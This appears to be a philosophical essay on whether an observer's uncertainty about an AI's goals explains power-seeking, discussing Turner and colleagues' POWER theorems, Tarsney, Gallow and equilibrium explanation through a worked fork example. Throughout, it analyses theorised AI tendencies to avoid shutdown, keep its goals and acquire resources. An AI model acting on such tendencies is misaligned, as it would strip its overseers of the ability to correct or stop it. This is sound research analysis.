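# Whether an observer's uncertainty about an AI's goals can explain what the AI does

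## Where uncertainty about an AI's goals enters arguments about power-seeking

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, serve many different goals. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to compute digits of pi would both stop making progress if someone switched them off, and both could do more with more computers. Since at least Stephen Omohundro's work in 2008, AI safety researchers have argued from this claim that highly capable AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire power, possibly at the expense of people.

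Arguments about power-seeking can't assume that an AI has a particular goal, because nobody knows what goals future systems will have. Mathematical versions of these arguments replace the unknown goal with a goal distribution, which assigns probabilities to the goals an AI might have. The AI acts on the goal it has, whereas the probabilities are naturally read as somebody's uncertainty about that goal. An observer is anyone who forecasts or explains the AI's behaviour from outside, such as a developer, an auditor or a member of the public. Whether the observer knows the goal, is wrong about it or has no idea, the AI will behave the same way as long as the observer doesn't intervene.

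### Bostrom's thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. A final goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. Bostrom's candidates for convergent instrumental goals are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

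Bostrom introduced the instrumental convergence thesis as a tool for predicting what a superintelligent AI would do. The same paper's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. This seems to make its behaviour hard to predict, but Bostrom gave three ways an observer could still do so. If the designers are competent, the AI will pursue the goal they gave it. If the AI is a copy of a human mind, it may keep human motives. If neither applies, an observer can ask which means would serve almost any goal, and expect the AI to pursue those "even if we know virtually nothing about that superintelligence's final goals". Arbital's introductory article *Instrumental convergence* starts from a similar case, in which a traveller on a distant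 planet finds giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables and concludes that somebody built them for a purpose, without knowing whether the product was cars or computers.

Bostrom's sentence moves from what would be useful to what agents will do, and critics have separated the two claims. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter too. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), similarly argues that a billion dollars would be useful to have, but for most people it isn't worth the years it would take to get. To predict what an AI will do, one therefore has to weigh the means against everything else the AI cares about. The mathematical models do this by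 writing the whole goal down as a set of numbers and assuming that the agent always takes the best available course.

### States, rewards and optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents the model at the centre of the debate. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard tool of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards). The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number and represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that names an action for each state.

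Later rewards count for less: a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal for a reward function $R$ if no other policy achieves a higher discounted total from any state. The optimal value, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, is the discounted total that an optimal policy achieves from state $s$.

Turner and colleagues' approach is distinctive because it holds the environment fixed and varies the reward function. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, one can keep the maze and the ghosts, discard the score, and ask which moves would be best under other scoring rules, most of them nothing like the original. They argue that under the great majority of these rules, it is a bad idea to run into a ghost straight away, because the player can then reach only the "game over" screen and loses access to thousands of other outcomes.

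The model makes two idealisations. It assumes that the AI acts optimally, though Turner and colleagues caution that real systems that learn from experience rarely do. It also uses "reward function" to mean the AI's goal, whereas the reward that engineers use in training is a signal for adjusting the system, and the system need not end up aiming at it.

### POWER and optimality probability

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with so many plans, and a person in restraints has little of it. They turn the idea into a measure of states, which they write in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

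$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the goal distribution. For each reward function $R$ drawn from it, we take the most reward an agent with that goal could collect starting from $s$ and subtract the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can't affect because it is already there. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over all the draws. The fraction in front rescales the total to roughly a reward per step and keeps it from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An action is more POWER-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

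Optimality probability is a measure of actions:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma) = \mathbb{P}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(\text{some policy optimal for } R \text{ takes action } a \text{ in state } s\big)$$

This is the probability that a goal drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ makes $a$ a best move. Turner and colleagues start from this quantity when they write that optimal policies "tend" to do something.

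A state's POWER and the probability that going there is optimal need not agree. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which going north leads to every lasting outcome that going north-east leads to, plus one more. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the northern state has POWER 3/4 and the north-eastern state 2/3. But going north is optimal with probability 1/3, because for most goals it is a detour.

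Neither formula has a value without $\mathcal{D}$, because one is an average over $\mathcal{D}$ and the other is a probability under it. The choice of $\mathcal{D}$ can also overturn the result. Suppose $\mathcal{D}$ is a known-goal distribution, which puts all its probability on a single goal (the papers call it "degenerate"). POWER then measures only how well an agent with that goal could do. Turner and colleagues point out that if the goal is to be in an inescapable dead end, that dead end has as much POWER as any state can have. So a claim that one state has more POWER than another is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution.

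### A fork with three outcomes

In a small example, an AI stands at a fork. Going left leads to permanent shutdown (S). Going right leads to a second fork, where the AI can choose between two other permanent outcomes, A and B. The AI wants exactly one of the three outcomes. Its reward function gives that outcome 1 at every step and everything else 0. An outsider knows the layout but nothing about the AI, and has a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 1/3 in each goal.

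| The AI's goal | Outsider's credence | Best reward per step after going left | Best reward per step after going right | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | goes left |
| A | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | goes right |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | goes right |

Averaging over the three goals gives the state on the left POWER 1/3 and the state on the right POWER 2/3, whatever the discount rate. The optimality probability of going right is also 2/3, so the outsider assigns that probability to "right". POWER and optimality probability coincide here because the goals are all-or-nothing. If the rewards of S, A and B were independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left would have POWER 1/2, the expected value of one draw, and the right would have POWER 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

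In the table, an AI that wants S always goes left, and an AI that wants A or B always goes right. If the outsider watched a thousand such AIs, with the three goals equally common among them, about 667 would go right, and each would do the same on a second run. The two-thirds figure therefore describes the outsider's confidence that an AI will go right, or the share of the thousand that do, rather than randomness in any one AI's choice.

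### Whose uncertainty?

The literature interprets the probabilities in $\mathcal{D}$ in three ways, and some texts use more than one.

In these arguments, the probabilities assigned to an AI's possible goals are most often an observer's credences. Turner and colleagues speak of "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function" and ask what behaviour to expect given those beliefs. They mention that a company may know exactly where it will deploy a system but not the final form of its reward shaping (extra rewards that engineers add to speed up learning) or of its intrinsic motivation (rewards the system generates for itself, for example for exploring). They also mention that someone may want to reason about future systems whose details nobody knows yet.

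Philosophers who have rebuilt the argument outside reinforcement learning are more explicit. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, assigns probabilities over every set of desires Sia could have, and tells the reader to think of this as "our probability distribution over Sia's desires". Sia's beliefs about the world and what each act would cause enter the calculation separately. An act passes Gallow's test if the probability that Sia chooses it from $n$ acts is greater than $1/n$. At the fork there are two acts, so going right passes because its probability is 2/3, which is above 1/2.

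Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise uses randomly generated goals to represent ignorance about what an agent ultimately wants, and derives the conditions their distribution must meet from that ignorance. Swapping the values of two outcomes must leave the probability unchanged, because someone who knows nothing has no reason to favour either outcome. The distribution must not rule out any region of possible goals in advance. It must also give probability zero to complete indifference, since a system that cares about nothing hardly counts as an agent. The outsider at the fork treats S, A and B alike, as the swapping condition requires, but is certain that the AI cares about only one outcome, which Tarsney's conditions don't allow. The chance of going right is still 2/3 under Tarsney's conditions if exact ties have probability zero, because each of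 the three outcomes is equally likely to be the AI's favourite.

Thorstad describes the same model differently. Turner and colleagues model an outside observer's beliefs about the agent. Thorstad writes that "agents have some credences c over possible reward functions", and then refers to the agent's credences about reward, which would make the AI itself uncertain about its goals. A page later, the credences are ones "we might have". This may just be loose phrasing, and Thorstad's objections to the theorems do not depend on it, but taking the first wording literally would change the model.

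This is because the formula for POWER takes each goal as given and averages the *optimal* values, so each AI in the average knows its goal and follows the best policy for it. Suppose instead that an AI at the fork has credence 1/3 in each goal and never learns which is its own. If it goes right, it must pick A or B blindly, and it has a 1/3 chance of being correct, the same as on the left. The right-hand state gets 2/3 only if the AI knows its goal by the time it reaches the second junction. An AI could be unsure of its own goal, and that would have consequences of its own, but $\mathcal{D}$ does not represent that doubt in Turner and colleagues' definitions.

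The remaining answer is that the probabilities don't represent anyone's beliefs. Right after listing reasons why an observer might be unsure, Turner and colleagues add that their results "do not hinge on such uncertainty", since they also hold for known-goal distributions. The abstract of the paper's conference version, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), describes what "most reward functions" make optimal and doesn't mention anyone's beliefs. On this reading, $\mathcal{D}$ is a weighted set of possible goals, closer to a list of test cases than to an opinion. Two of the three goals at the fork favour going right, and this would still be true if everyone knew for certain that this AI wants S.

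This reading suits the idea of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, because what the range contains doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Its weakness is that the goals have to be weighted. One can count three goals, but when there are infinitely many, "most" has no meaning until someone chooses a way of measuring them, and Turner and colleagues concede that what optimal policies tend to look like "seems to depend on one's prior beliefs". They address this by comparing each goal with the versions of it that result from swapping which states receive which rewards, so that the count no longer depends on a single favoured distribution.

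### What to expect, and why it happens

People use arguments about power-seeking to answer two questions: what we should expect an AI to do, and why it does it. Answering the second question takes an explanation, but answering the first takes only a forecast, which can be good without saying why the thing happens. A falling barometer, for example, is a good sign of a storm but doesn't cause it.

A similar problem arises in physics. Nobody knows the position and speed of every molecule in a cup of hot coffee with an ice cube in it, so physicists treat all the arrangements that fit their measurements as equally likely, and calculate that the cube will almost certainly melt within ten minutes. On one traditional view, "equally likely" just means that for all we know it could be any of them. In a review of David Albert's *Time and Chance*, Huggett relays Albert's objection that the calculation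 would then begin and end with statements about our ignorance, and "our evolving ignorance can't be sufficient to explain the ice cube's melting". Albert instead argues that nearly all the arrangements the cup could be in lead to melting, and that the probabilities are objective and depend on how often things actually happen. Huggett agrees, but adds that the ignorance is real and still has a place. We have learned from experience how often such things occur, and have fitted our credences to that.

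The same complaint applies to the fork. The outsider's credence of 2/3 doesn't make an AI go right, just as a physicist's ignorance doesn't make ice melt. The support that Huggett finds for equal credences applies less well to the fork, because people have watched many drinks cool, but nobody has a record of how often superintelligent machines have each possible goal. The proportions also differ, since almost every arrangement of the molecules leads to melting, whereas one goal in three at the fork leads left.

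Suppose the AI has gone left. The outsider gave this a probability of 1/3, and one such outcome is not evidence that the forecast was bad. But the AI went left because it wants S and S is on the left, and the 1/3 adds nothing to that explanation. The AI would still have gone left if the outsider had different credences, such as those of a developer who knows how the AI was trained, but it would have gone right if it had a different goal.

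This still leaves open why so many of the thousand machines went right when their goals had so little in common. The outsider's credences don't explain that either, and listing each machine's goal seems to miss the fact that two of the three outcomes lie to the right. The layout was like that before anyone formed a belief about it. Whether the layout also helps explain what a single machine did, or only what the crowd did, is disputed.

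## The view that the probabilities are forecasts made by an observer

Whether or not the layout of the fork explains an AI's choice, someone has to decide whether to switch the AI on without being able to see its goals. Suppose an AI on the right-hand road would do 30 units of damage, and a guard who could prevent this costs 10. The guard is worth paying for if the chance of the AI going right is above one third. An outsider who puts that chance at 2/3 should therefore pay, and doesn't need to know whether the AI's goal is A or B. Life insurers can similarly set a fair premium for a large group of forty-year-olds without knowing what will kill any of them.

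On one view, arguments about power-seeking only supply credences for such decisions. This is close to what Bostrom wanted from the instrumental convergence thesis, and it suits the time when the decision matters most, before anyone has seen the system act. Tarsney sets out the argument for worrying about AI in roughly these terms. If agents with most possible goals seek power by default, and it is hard to be sure that training has removed the tendency, then nobody should be extremely confident before a new agent's first deployment that it won't seek power. This conclusion about confidence could be correct even if the agent turned out to be harmless. The forecast needn't be precise. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent having power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about.

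### From "our beliefs" to "most reward functions"

Turner and colleagues rewrote their paper several times between 2019 and 2021, changing its main claim. In the abstract of an early version, they limited the claim to "a class of neutral reward function distributions". Neutral meant that each state's reward was a separate draw from the same distribution, so no state was more likely than any other to be the valuable one. The phrase "our prior beliefs" comes from this version, and Turner later summarised the early results as being about someone who is "maximally uncertain about the agent's objective".

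Even an observer who regards all the states alike has to assume some distribution of rewards, and that assumption affects the probabilities. The early version includes an environment where going up and going right are equally likely to be optimal if rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1. If high rewards are more common than low ones (so that the chance of a reward below $x$ is $x^2$ instead of $x$), the probability that going up is optimal becomes $(10+3\gamma-3\gamma^2)/20$, or about 54% when the discount rate is 1/2.

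By June 2021 the abstract claimed that optimal policies should be expected to seek power "for most prior beliefs one might have about the agent's reward function", including when the reward function is known. The mathematics also no longer relied on neutral distributions. Turner had searched on and off for half a year for a way to do without them, and found it in permutations, which swap the states that receive each reward. An observer can start with any belief about the AI's goal, however lopsided, and permute it in every possible way. In the environments that the theorems cover, under at least half of the resulting beliefs, the power-seeking action is at least as likely to be optimal as the alternative.

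In the conference version, Turner and colleagues call their work a theory of "the statistical tendencies of optimal policies", and in the abstract they count reward functions instead of beliefs. Both wordings fit the newer mathematics. A distribution that puts all its probability on one goal is also a belief, held by someone certain of the AI's goal, and permuting that distribution just permutes the goal. The claim about most reward functions is therefore a special case of the claim about most beliefs, and Turner presents them that way in his summary. There he explains why the neutral distributions were dropped but gives no reason for removing beliefs from the abstract, so the new wording is weak evidence that anyone had rejected the forecasting view.

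The result about most beliefs is of limited use to a forecaster, who has only one set of beliefs and needs to know whether it belongs to the majority. A developer with good evidence that the AI at the fork wants S should expect it to go left, even though most beliefs favour going right.

### Tarsney's random agent

An observer with no evidence about an AI's goals needs some other basis for assigning probabilities to them. Tarsney tries to make only the assumptions that this ignorance justifies. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree to one of a finite number of outcomes. Its goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. With three outcomes, each possible goal is a point in a cube, and the observer spreads probability over the cube.

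This cube illustrates the three conditions that Tarsney derives from ignorance. Under symmetry, the points (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) are equally likely. Under regularity, every part of the cube with any volume gets some probability. Under non-uniformity, the diagonal where all three outcomes are worth the same gets none.

A random agent is one whose utility function is drawn from a distribution with all three properties. It maximises expected utility and chooses at random between tied options. Apart from these ties, the only randomness is in which agent the observer gets.

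Tarsney requires a tendency to hold under every distribution that meets the three conditions, rather than assuming that utilities are evenly spread or that the utility of one outcome is independent of the utility of another, because ignorance doesn't justify either assumption. A tendency is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the favoured option as the alternative, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Two observers can therefore disagree about how likely the agent is to choose the favoured option, but if the tendency is strictly convergent, they have to agree that the agent is more likely to choose it than the alternative. Many pairs of options can't be ranked under this requirement.

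Suppose the left-hand road leads to A, and the right-hand road leads to a choice between A and B. A random agent that prefers B goes right. One that prefers A can get it either way, so it tosses a coin. The agent is equally likely to prefer A or B, so it goes right with probability 3/4 if there is zero chance that it values them equally. If that chance is positive, the probability of going right is lower but still above 1/2.

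An AI might also dislike seeking power, regardless of what the power would bring. Tarsney thinks this possibility would prevent any tendency from being absolutely convergent, because the dislike could be arbitrarily strong. But weak and strict convergence might still hold, because to an observer who knows nothing about the AI's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it.

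### Gallow's superintelligent agent

Gallow represents the desires of an imagined agent, Sia, with a function $D$ that assigns each possible world $W$ a number $D(W)$. The higher the number, the better that world satisfies Sia's desires. The probabilities range over all such functions, and Gallow calls them ours. Gallow grants Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, along with the claim that if nobody designs Sia's desires, we should think of them as a random draw from all possible desires.

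Gallow assumes that we expect every world to satisfy Sia's desires to the same degree, and that our uncertainty about each world is symmetric around that value. Gallow also assumes independence, meaning that learning how much Sia wants one world doesn't change our beliefs about how much it wants another. Tarsney does not assume independence, but assuming it makes more definite results possible.

One result is that in any single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. This applies even if one act is seizing a power station and the other is leaving it alone. Differences appear once there are three or more acts. Sia judges an act by its expected utility, $\sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W)$, where $P_A(W)$ is the probability Sia gives to world $W$ on the supposition that it performs act $A$. If our uncertainty about every $D(W)$ follows the same bell curve, with standard deviation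 $\sigma$, then the standard deviation of our uncertainty about the act's expected utility is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is $\sigma$ if the act is certain to lead to one world, but $\sigma/2$ if it could equally well lead to any of four, because good and bad worlds partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. This biases Sia towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration, the probabilities of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

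Gallow finds a second bias, towards keeping present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. Changing them leads to one possible world, while keeping them lets Sia choose the better of two. If $D$ for all three worlds comes from the same distribution, the world with changed desires is the best of the three a third of the time, so Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow claims only that the probability is above one half, and not that this holds in every such decision.

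The same reasoning produces a third bias, towards options that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and Sia has to take one, the first is its favourite only one time in ten, so it will probably wait.

A bias towards options that lead to more choices can favour risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to play, other things being equal. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement, and concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building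 a superintelligence.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to choose either. Even when a bias makes one act more likely than the others, the other acts keep a minimum probability. If the worlds specify which act Sia performs, each act on a menu of $n$ has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% for three acts.

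Recording the act also changes the forecast when the left road leads to A and the right road leads to a choice between A and B. Gallow prefers to treat reaching A by the left and by the right as different worlds, because Sia might care how it got there. Going left then leads to one world, while going right lets Sia choose the better of two. If all three values come from the same distribution, Sia goes right with probability 2/3, compared with 3/4 for Tarsney's random agent. Both models are meant to capture ignorance about an agent's goals, and both make going right more likely than going left, but the observer still has to decide what an AI could care about before calculating a probability.

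### Is the forecast only about our ignorance?

If the 2/3 at the original fork is just an outsider's credence, "this AI will probably go right" may seem to say only that the outsider doesn't know what the AI wants. To see how far this is true, one can split the forecast into its parts:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_{g} P(g)\,P(\text{right}\mid g)$$

Here $g$ runs over the possible goals S, A and B, and the sum is $\tfrac13\times 0+\tfrac13\times 1+\tfrac13\times 1=\tfrac23$. Each $\tfrac13$ is how likely the outsider thinks it is that the AI has that goal. The 0 and the two 1s are claims about what an AI with each goal would do, and the outsider could be wrong about them. If somebody moved A to the left-hand road, the correct forecast would drop to $\tfrac13$, even though the outsider would know no more about the AI's goal than before.

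The theorems are mainly about this factual part, and applying them requires a description of the choice the AI faces. Gallow sees a natural way to assign probabilities to the desires Sia might have, but no natural way to assign them to the decisions Sia might face. Anyone forecasting a real system's behaviour therefore also has to judge which choices it will face.

The outsider's credences can also be accurate or inaccurate. One standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the three goals are equally common among a thousand AIs, an outsider who says 2/3 each time scores about 0.22. If training has instead made 900 of the thousand want S, while the other 100 want A or B, the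 same forecast scores about 0.41, much worse than always saying 50%. The forecast may have been reasonable given what the outsider knew about the goals, but it was still inaccurate.

Forecasts based on ignorance are weakest in assuming that an AI's goals are random. Tarsney says outright that the paper gives no argument for regarding the goals of actual future AIs as random or nearly random, and that these AIs could predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. Gallow accepts random desires for the sake of argument, but notes that an AI trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to have any other given desire. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on whether future AI systems will have desires and which ones they are likely to have. An observer without such evidence still has to use some probabilities, and treating the possible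 goals alike is a defensible place to start, but the observer should revise the resulting forecast when evidence about the goals arrives.

### After the AI has acted

Suppose the AI at the original fork goes right. The outsider can infer that it doesn't want S, and should raise the credences in A and B from 1/3 to 1/2 each. But an auditor who asks why this AI went right wants to know whether it wanted A or B, and the forecast that it would go right was 2/3 in either case. The AI's goal affects what it will do at the next junction and what would have stopped it from going right at this one. If the road to B had been closed beforehand, an AI that wants B would have had no reason to go right, but an AI that wants A would still have done so.

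Someone who takes the forecasting view can accept this, because the forecast was meant to help people decide what to do before the AI acted, not to explain what this AI did. Forecasting accurately also doesn't require understanding why AIs with different goals so often take the same road. An outsider who had copied a reliable colleague's list of the goals that lead an AI to go right would forecast as well as one who had studied the map.

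## The view that the environment explains why many goals lead to the same behaviour

A list of the goals that lead right is enough to make a forecast, but explaining why more goals lead right than left requires the map. Some researchers interpret the mathematics of power-seeking as a description of the environment. They think AIs with very different goals behave alike because the environment makes the same first steps useful for most of those goals, and an observer's uncertainty is not part of the explanation. Turner wrote in 2021 that the structure of an agent's environment often causes instrumental convergence, and the proof behind this claim relies on swapping labels.

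### Swapping labels at the fork

Suppose the AI at the fork cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only where it ends up matters. Its goal gives S a score of 3, A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, so it goes left. If the scores of S and A are swapped and the roads stay the same, an AI with the new goal goes right, because A now has the highest score. The orbit of a goal is the set of all versions of it that permutations like this one produce. Three different scores can be assigned to three outcomes in six ways, so this orbit has six members.

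| Scores of S, A and B | What the AI does | After swapping S and A | After swapping S and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | goes left | goes right | goes right |
| 3, 1, 2 | goes left | goes right | goes right |
| 2, 3, 1 | goes right | goes left | goes right |
| 1, 3, 2 | goes right | goes left | goes right |
| 2, 1, 3 | goes right | goes right | goes left |
| 1, 2, 3 | goes right | goes right | goes left |

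Swapping S and A turns both of the goals that favour left into goals that favour right. It never turns two different goals into the same one, so at least as many goals must favour right as favour left. But the swap turns only two of the four goals that favour right into goals that favour left. The other two still favour right, because B has the highest score before and after the swap. No other relabelling can turn more than two of the four into goals that favour left, because only two goals favour left and different goals stay different.

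The argument also works for other scores. Whenever S has the highest score, swapping the scores of S and A gives A the highest score, so the same swap works for infinitely many goals.

Turner and colleagues extend this to larger environments by asking whether one part of the map contains a copy of another. In their main example, an agent can enter a room on the left or a room on the right. In the left-hand room it can stay in one state for ever, or keep moving between that state and a second one. In the right-hand room it can stay in either of two states, or move between them. Relabelling the states turns every option on the left into an option on the right, but the right-hand room also lets the agent stay in the second state, which it cannot do on the left. Each option is a whole course of action, recorded as the discounted number of visits to each state, so the argument also covers agents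 that care about what happens on the way. The theorem about optimal actions requires a real fork, so it would not apply if the agent could enter one of the rooms by a third route.

### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues' claim about most goals is a claim about every orbit. At the fork, it holds if, for every reward function $R$,

$$\#\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R): \text{right is better}\}\;\geq\;\#\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R): \text{left is better}\}.$$

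The symbol # means "the number of". Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the versions of a goal, which the right-hand road can draw but can't lose. A goal that gives all three outcomes the same score has only one version, and that version has no preference, so neither road gets a vote. "Most" is therefore weaker here than in everyday English. To make up for this, they add a second result that where the right-hand road offers strictly more, it gets more votes than the left in at least some orbits.

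Counting within orbits works even when there are infinitely many goals, because each orbit is finite and each goal belongs to exactly one. But the method counts every version of a goal once, and Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others. Someone who thinks the environment explains the shared behaviour can accept this, because counting goals doesn't require claiming that they are equally likely. The count is not itself a belief about an AI, though someone can use it to form one.

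Other ways of weighting the goals give weaker results. Turner also considered a weighting that makes a goal more probable the shorter the computer program that describes it. Adding a few lines that swap two labels turns a program for a left-favouring goal into one for a right-favouring goal. If those lines take $c$ bits, the right-favouring goals together are at least $2^{-c}$ times as probable as the left-favouring ones. For 20 bits, this lower bound is about one millionth. Turner expected the true ratio to be far higher, since many different swaps would work and some right-favouring goals have short programs of their own, but the proof doesn't establish this.

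Turner and colleagues also prove a result that covers many more environments, for agents that maximise their average reward. If such an agent could settle permanently in any of at least three states, then for each of those states, it is best not to settle there under most goals, in the sense above. Designers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so under most goals it is best to avoid it. The result also applies to a robot idling at one particular spot in the middle of a room, because that spot is one of many where it could stay. But the robot can pass through that spot and move on, whereas an agent that enters the shutdown state can no longer reach any other outcome.

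### When everyone knows the goal

Turner and colleagues say that their results don't depend on uncertainty about the AI's goal, because they also cover distributions in which the goal is known. Suppose everyone knows that the AI at the fork gives S a reward of 1 and everything else 0. The probability that going right is optimal is then 0. Moving the reward to A or to B produces two other known-goal distributions, and under each of them the probability is 1. Going right is therefore optimal under two of the three distributions, as the theorem requires, but this AI still goes left because its reward is at S.

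So Turner and colleagues are correct that no step of the proof uses anyone's doubt about the goal. But when the goal is known, the theorem establishes a fact only about most relabellings of it, which leaves open what the goal itself favours. Thorstad calls the relabelled goals "motivationally inert" because the AI pursues its own goal instead. Anyone who knows both the goal and the map can work out the best move without the theorem.

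Turner has compared the result to the computer game Minesweeper, in which players try to uncover squares without setting off hidden mines. Suppose a player learns that for every square, either it or its mirror image across the diagonal hides a mine. The player can then rule out any board where both squares in a mirrored pair are safe. The player also knows that for any method of choosing squares, either it or its mirror image will hit a mine at least half the time. But the player still can't tell whether one particular square is safe, and a player who has already looked under that square learns nothing more about it.

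The relabelled goals can still matter to someone who knows the intended goal, such as a developer worried about attaching a reward to the wrong outcome. How much they matter depends on which mistakes are likely.

### Explaining an outcome without its particular cause

Even if we can't use the theorem to predict which way an AI with a known goal will go, it might still explain why so many of a thousand AIs with different goals went to the right. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober described this kind of explanation in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983), where he argued that we can sometimes explain a system's state by showing that it would have reached that state from many different starting points.

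Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* discusses one of Sober's examples, in which natural selection acts on a population with two types of animal. Say that the two types do equally well when 60% of the animals are type A. Type A spreads when its share is below 60% and declines when its share is above. A biologist who finds the population at 60% can explain this by how each type's success depends on how common it is. The biologist doesn't need to know where the population started or which animals failed to breed, but not knowing these things is no part of the explanation.

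The explanation has exceptions, since a population that begins with no type A animals will stay that way. Sober distinguishes between a global equilibrium, which a system reaches from any starting point, and a local one, which it reaches only from a certain range of starting points. The narrower the range, the more detail an explanation needs about where the system began.

At the fork, the possible goals correspond to the starting points, and choosing the best available action corresponds to selection. Going right resembles a local equilibrium because one goal in three leads left, so explaining the turn requires ruling that goal out. "The AI wanted A or B, and both are on the right" does this without specifying which of the two the AI wanted. It also shows that an AI with the other goal would have made the same turn, which "the AI wanted A, and A is on the right" leaves out. In Pac-Man, running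 into the ghost leads to one outcome and staying alive leads to thousands, so explaining why the AI stays alive requires ruling out far fewer of the possible goals. The comparison with biology is limited because selection pushes a disturbed population back towards 60%, while nothing at the fork pushes an AI that wants S to the right.

Turner once proposed replacing the name "instrumental convergence" with "robust instrumentality", which fits this reading well. Andrew Critch, a co-author of the paper, had asked what was supposed to be converging, given that optimal policies don't move towards anything. The same means do stay useful when the goal changes. The new name didn't catch on, and Turner went back to the old one.

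In *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, Jackson and Pettit question the assumption that a more detailed explanation is always better. On that assumption, naming an AI's exact goal would always improve an explanation of its behaviour. They had already introduced the idea of program explanation in 1990. Suppose a sealed flask cracks as the water in it boils. A particular fast-moving molecule broke the glass, but the temperature also explains the crack, because water that hot was practically certain to contain some molecule able to break it. In their terms, the temperature "programs for" the crack. The layout of a map could likewise explain an AI's choice if nearly any goal the AI might have had would lead to the same choice. If only two in three of those goals would, the layout makes the choice much less certain than the temperature makes the crack.

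This kind of explanation applies to a particular AI that went right only if its actual goal favours going right and it went right because doing so served that goal. An AI that wants A might have a steering fault that always turns it right. Its goal favours the right-hand road, but it would have taken that road even if A and B had both been on the left. The layout therefore doesn't explain its turn, just as the temperature doesn't explain a crack in a flask that someone hit with a hammer.

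Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations are causal. Sober thought that listing many possible histories can fail to identify the cause. Pendergraft replies that an equilibrium explanation still gives causal information in a broader sense of the phrase, and gives up only the principle that more causal detail always makes an explanation better. Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, also defends a broadly causal approach that allows several distinct explanations of a single event. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues instead that many models of optimal behaviour explain things without accurately representing their causes.

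Rice's argument would help Turner and colleagues, whose model identifies the best policies but not how a real system comes to follow one. But it wouldn't remove the need to show that the AI's choice depends on where the outcomes are. A model of optimal behaviour would perfectly fit even the AI with the steering fault, because that AI behaves optimally for its goal.

### Which features of the world matter

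If the environment explains the behaviour, it would help to know which feature of the environment does so. "The right contains a copy of the left" is a very abstract answer, and it covers harmless as well as dangerous behaviour. For example, Turner and colleagues mention a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes possibilities, so their results suggest that optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. One reader observed that the same theorems could have been published as the good news that AI systems will tend to avoid irreversible changes. Turner replied that keeping options open at first doesn't mean keeping them open for good. In a branching tree of choices, most goals favour the branch with the most endpoints, but every agent eventually reaches one endpoint.

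John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, praised the early version of the theory in a review but thought it did not explain what produces convergence. In a Markov decision process, each state of the world has no internal parts. The model can represent that one state leads to another, but not that the first contains a factory and the second contains what the factory made. Wentworth preferred to model the world as many variables that influence one another.

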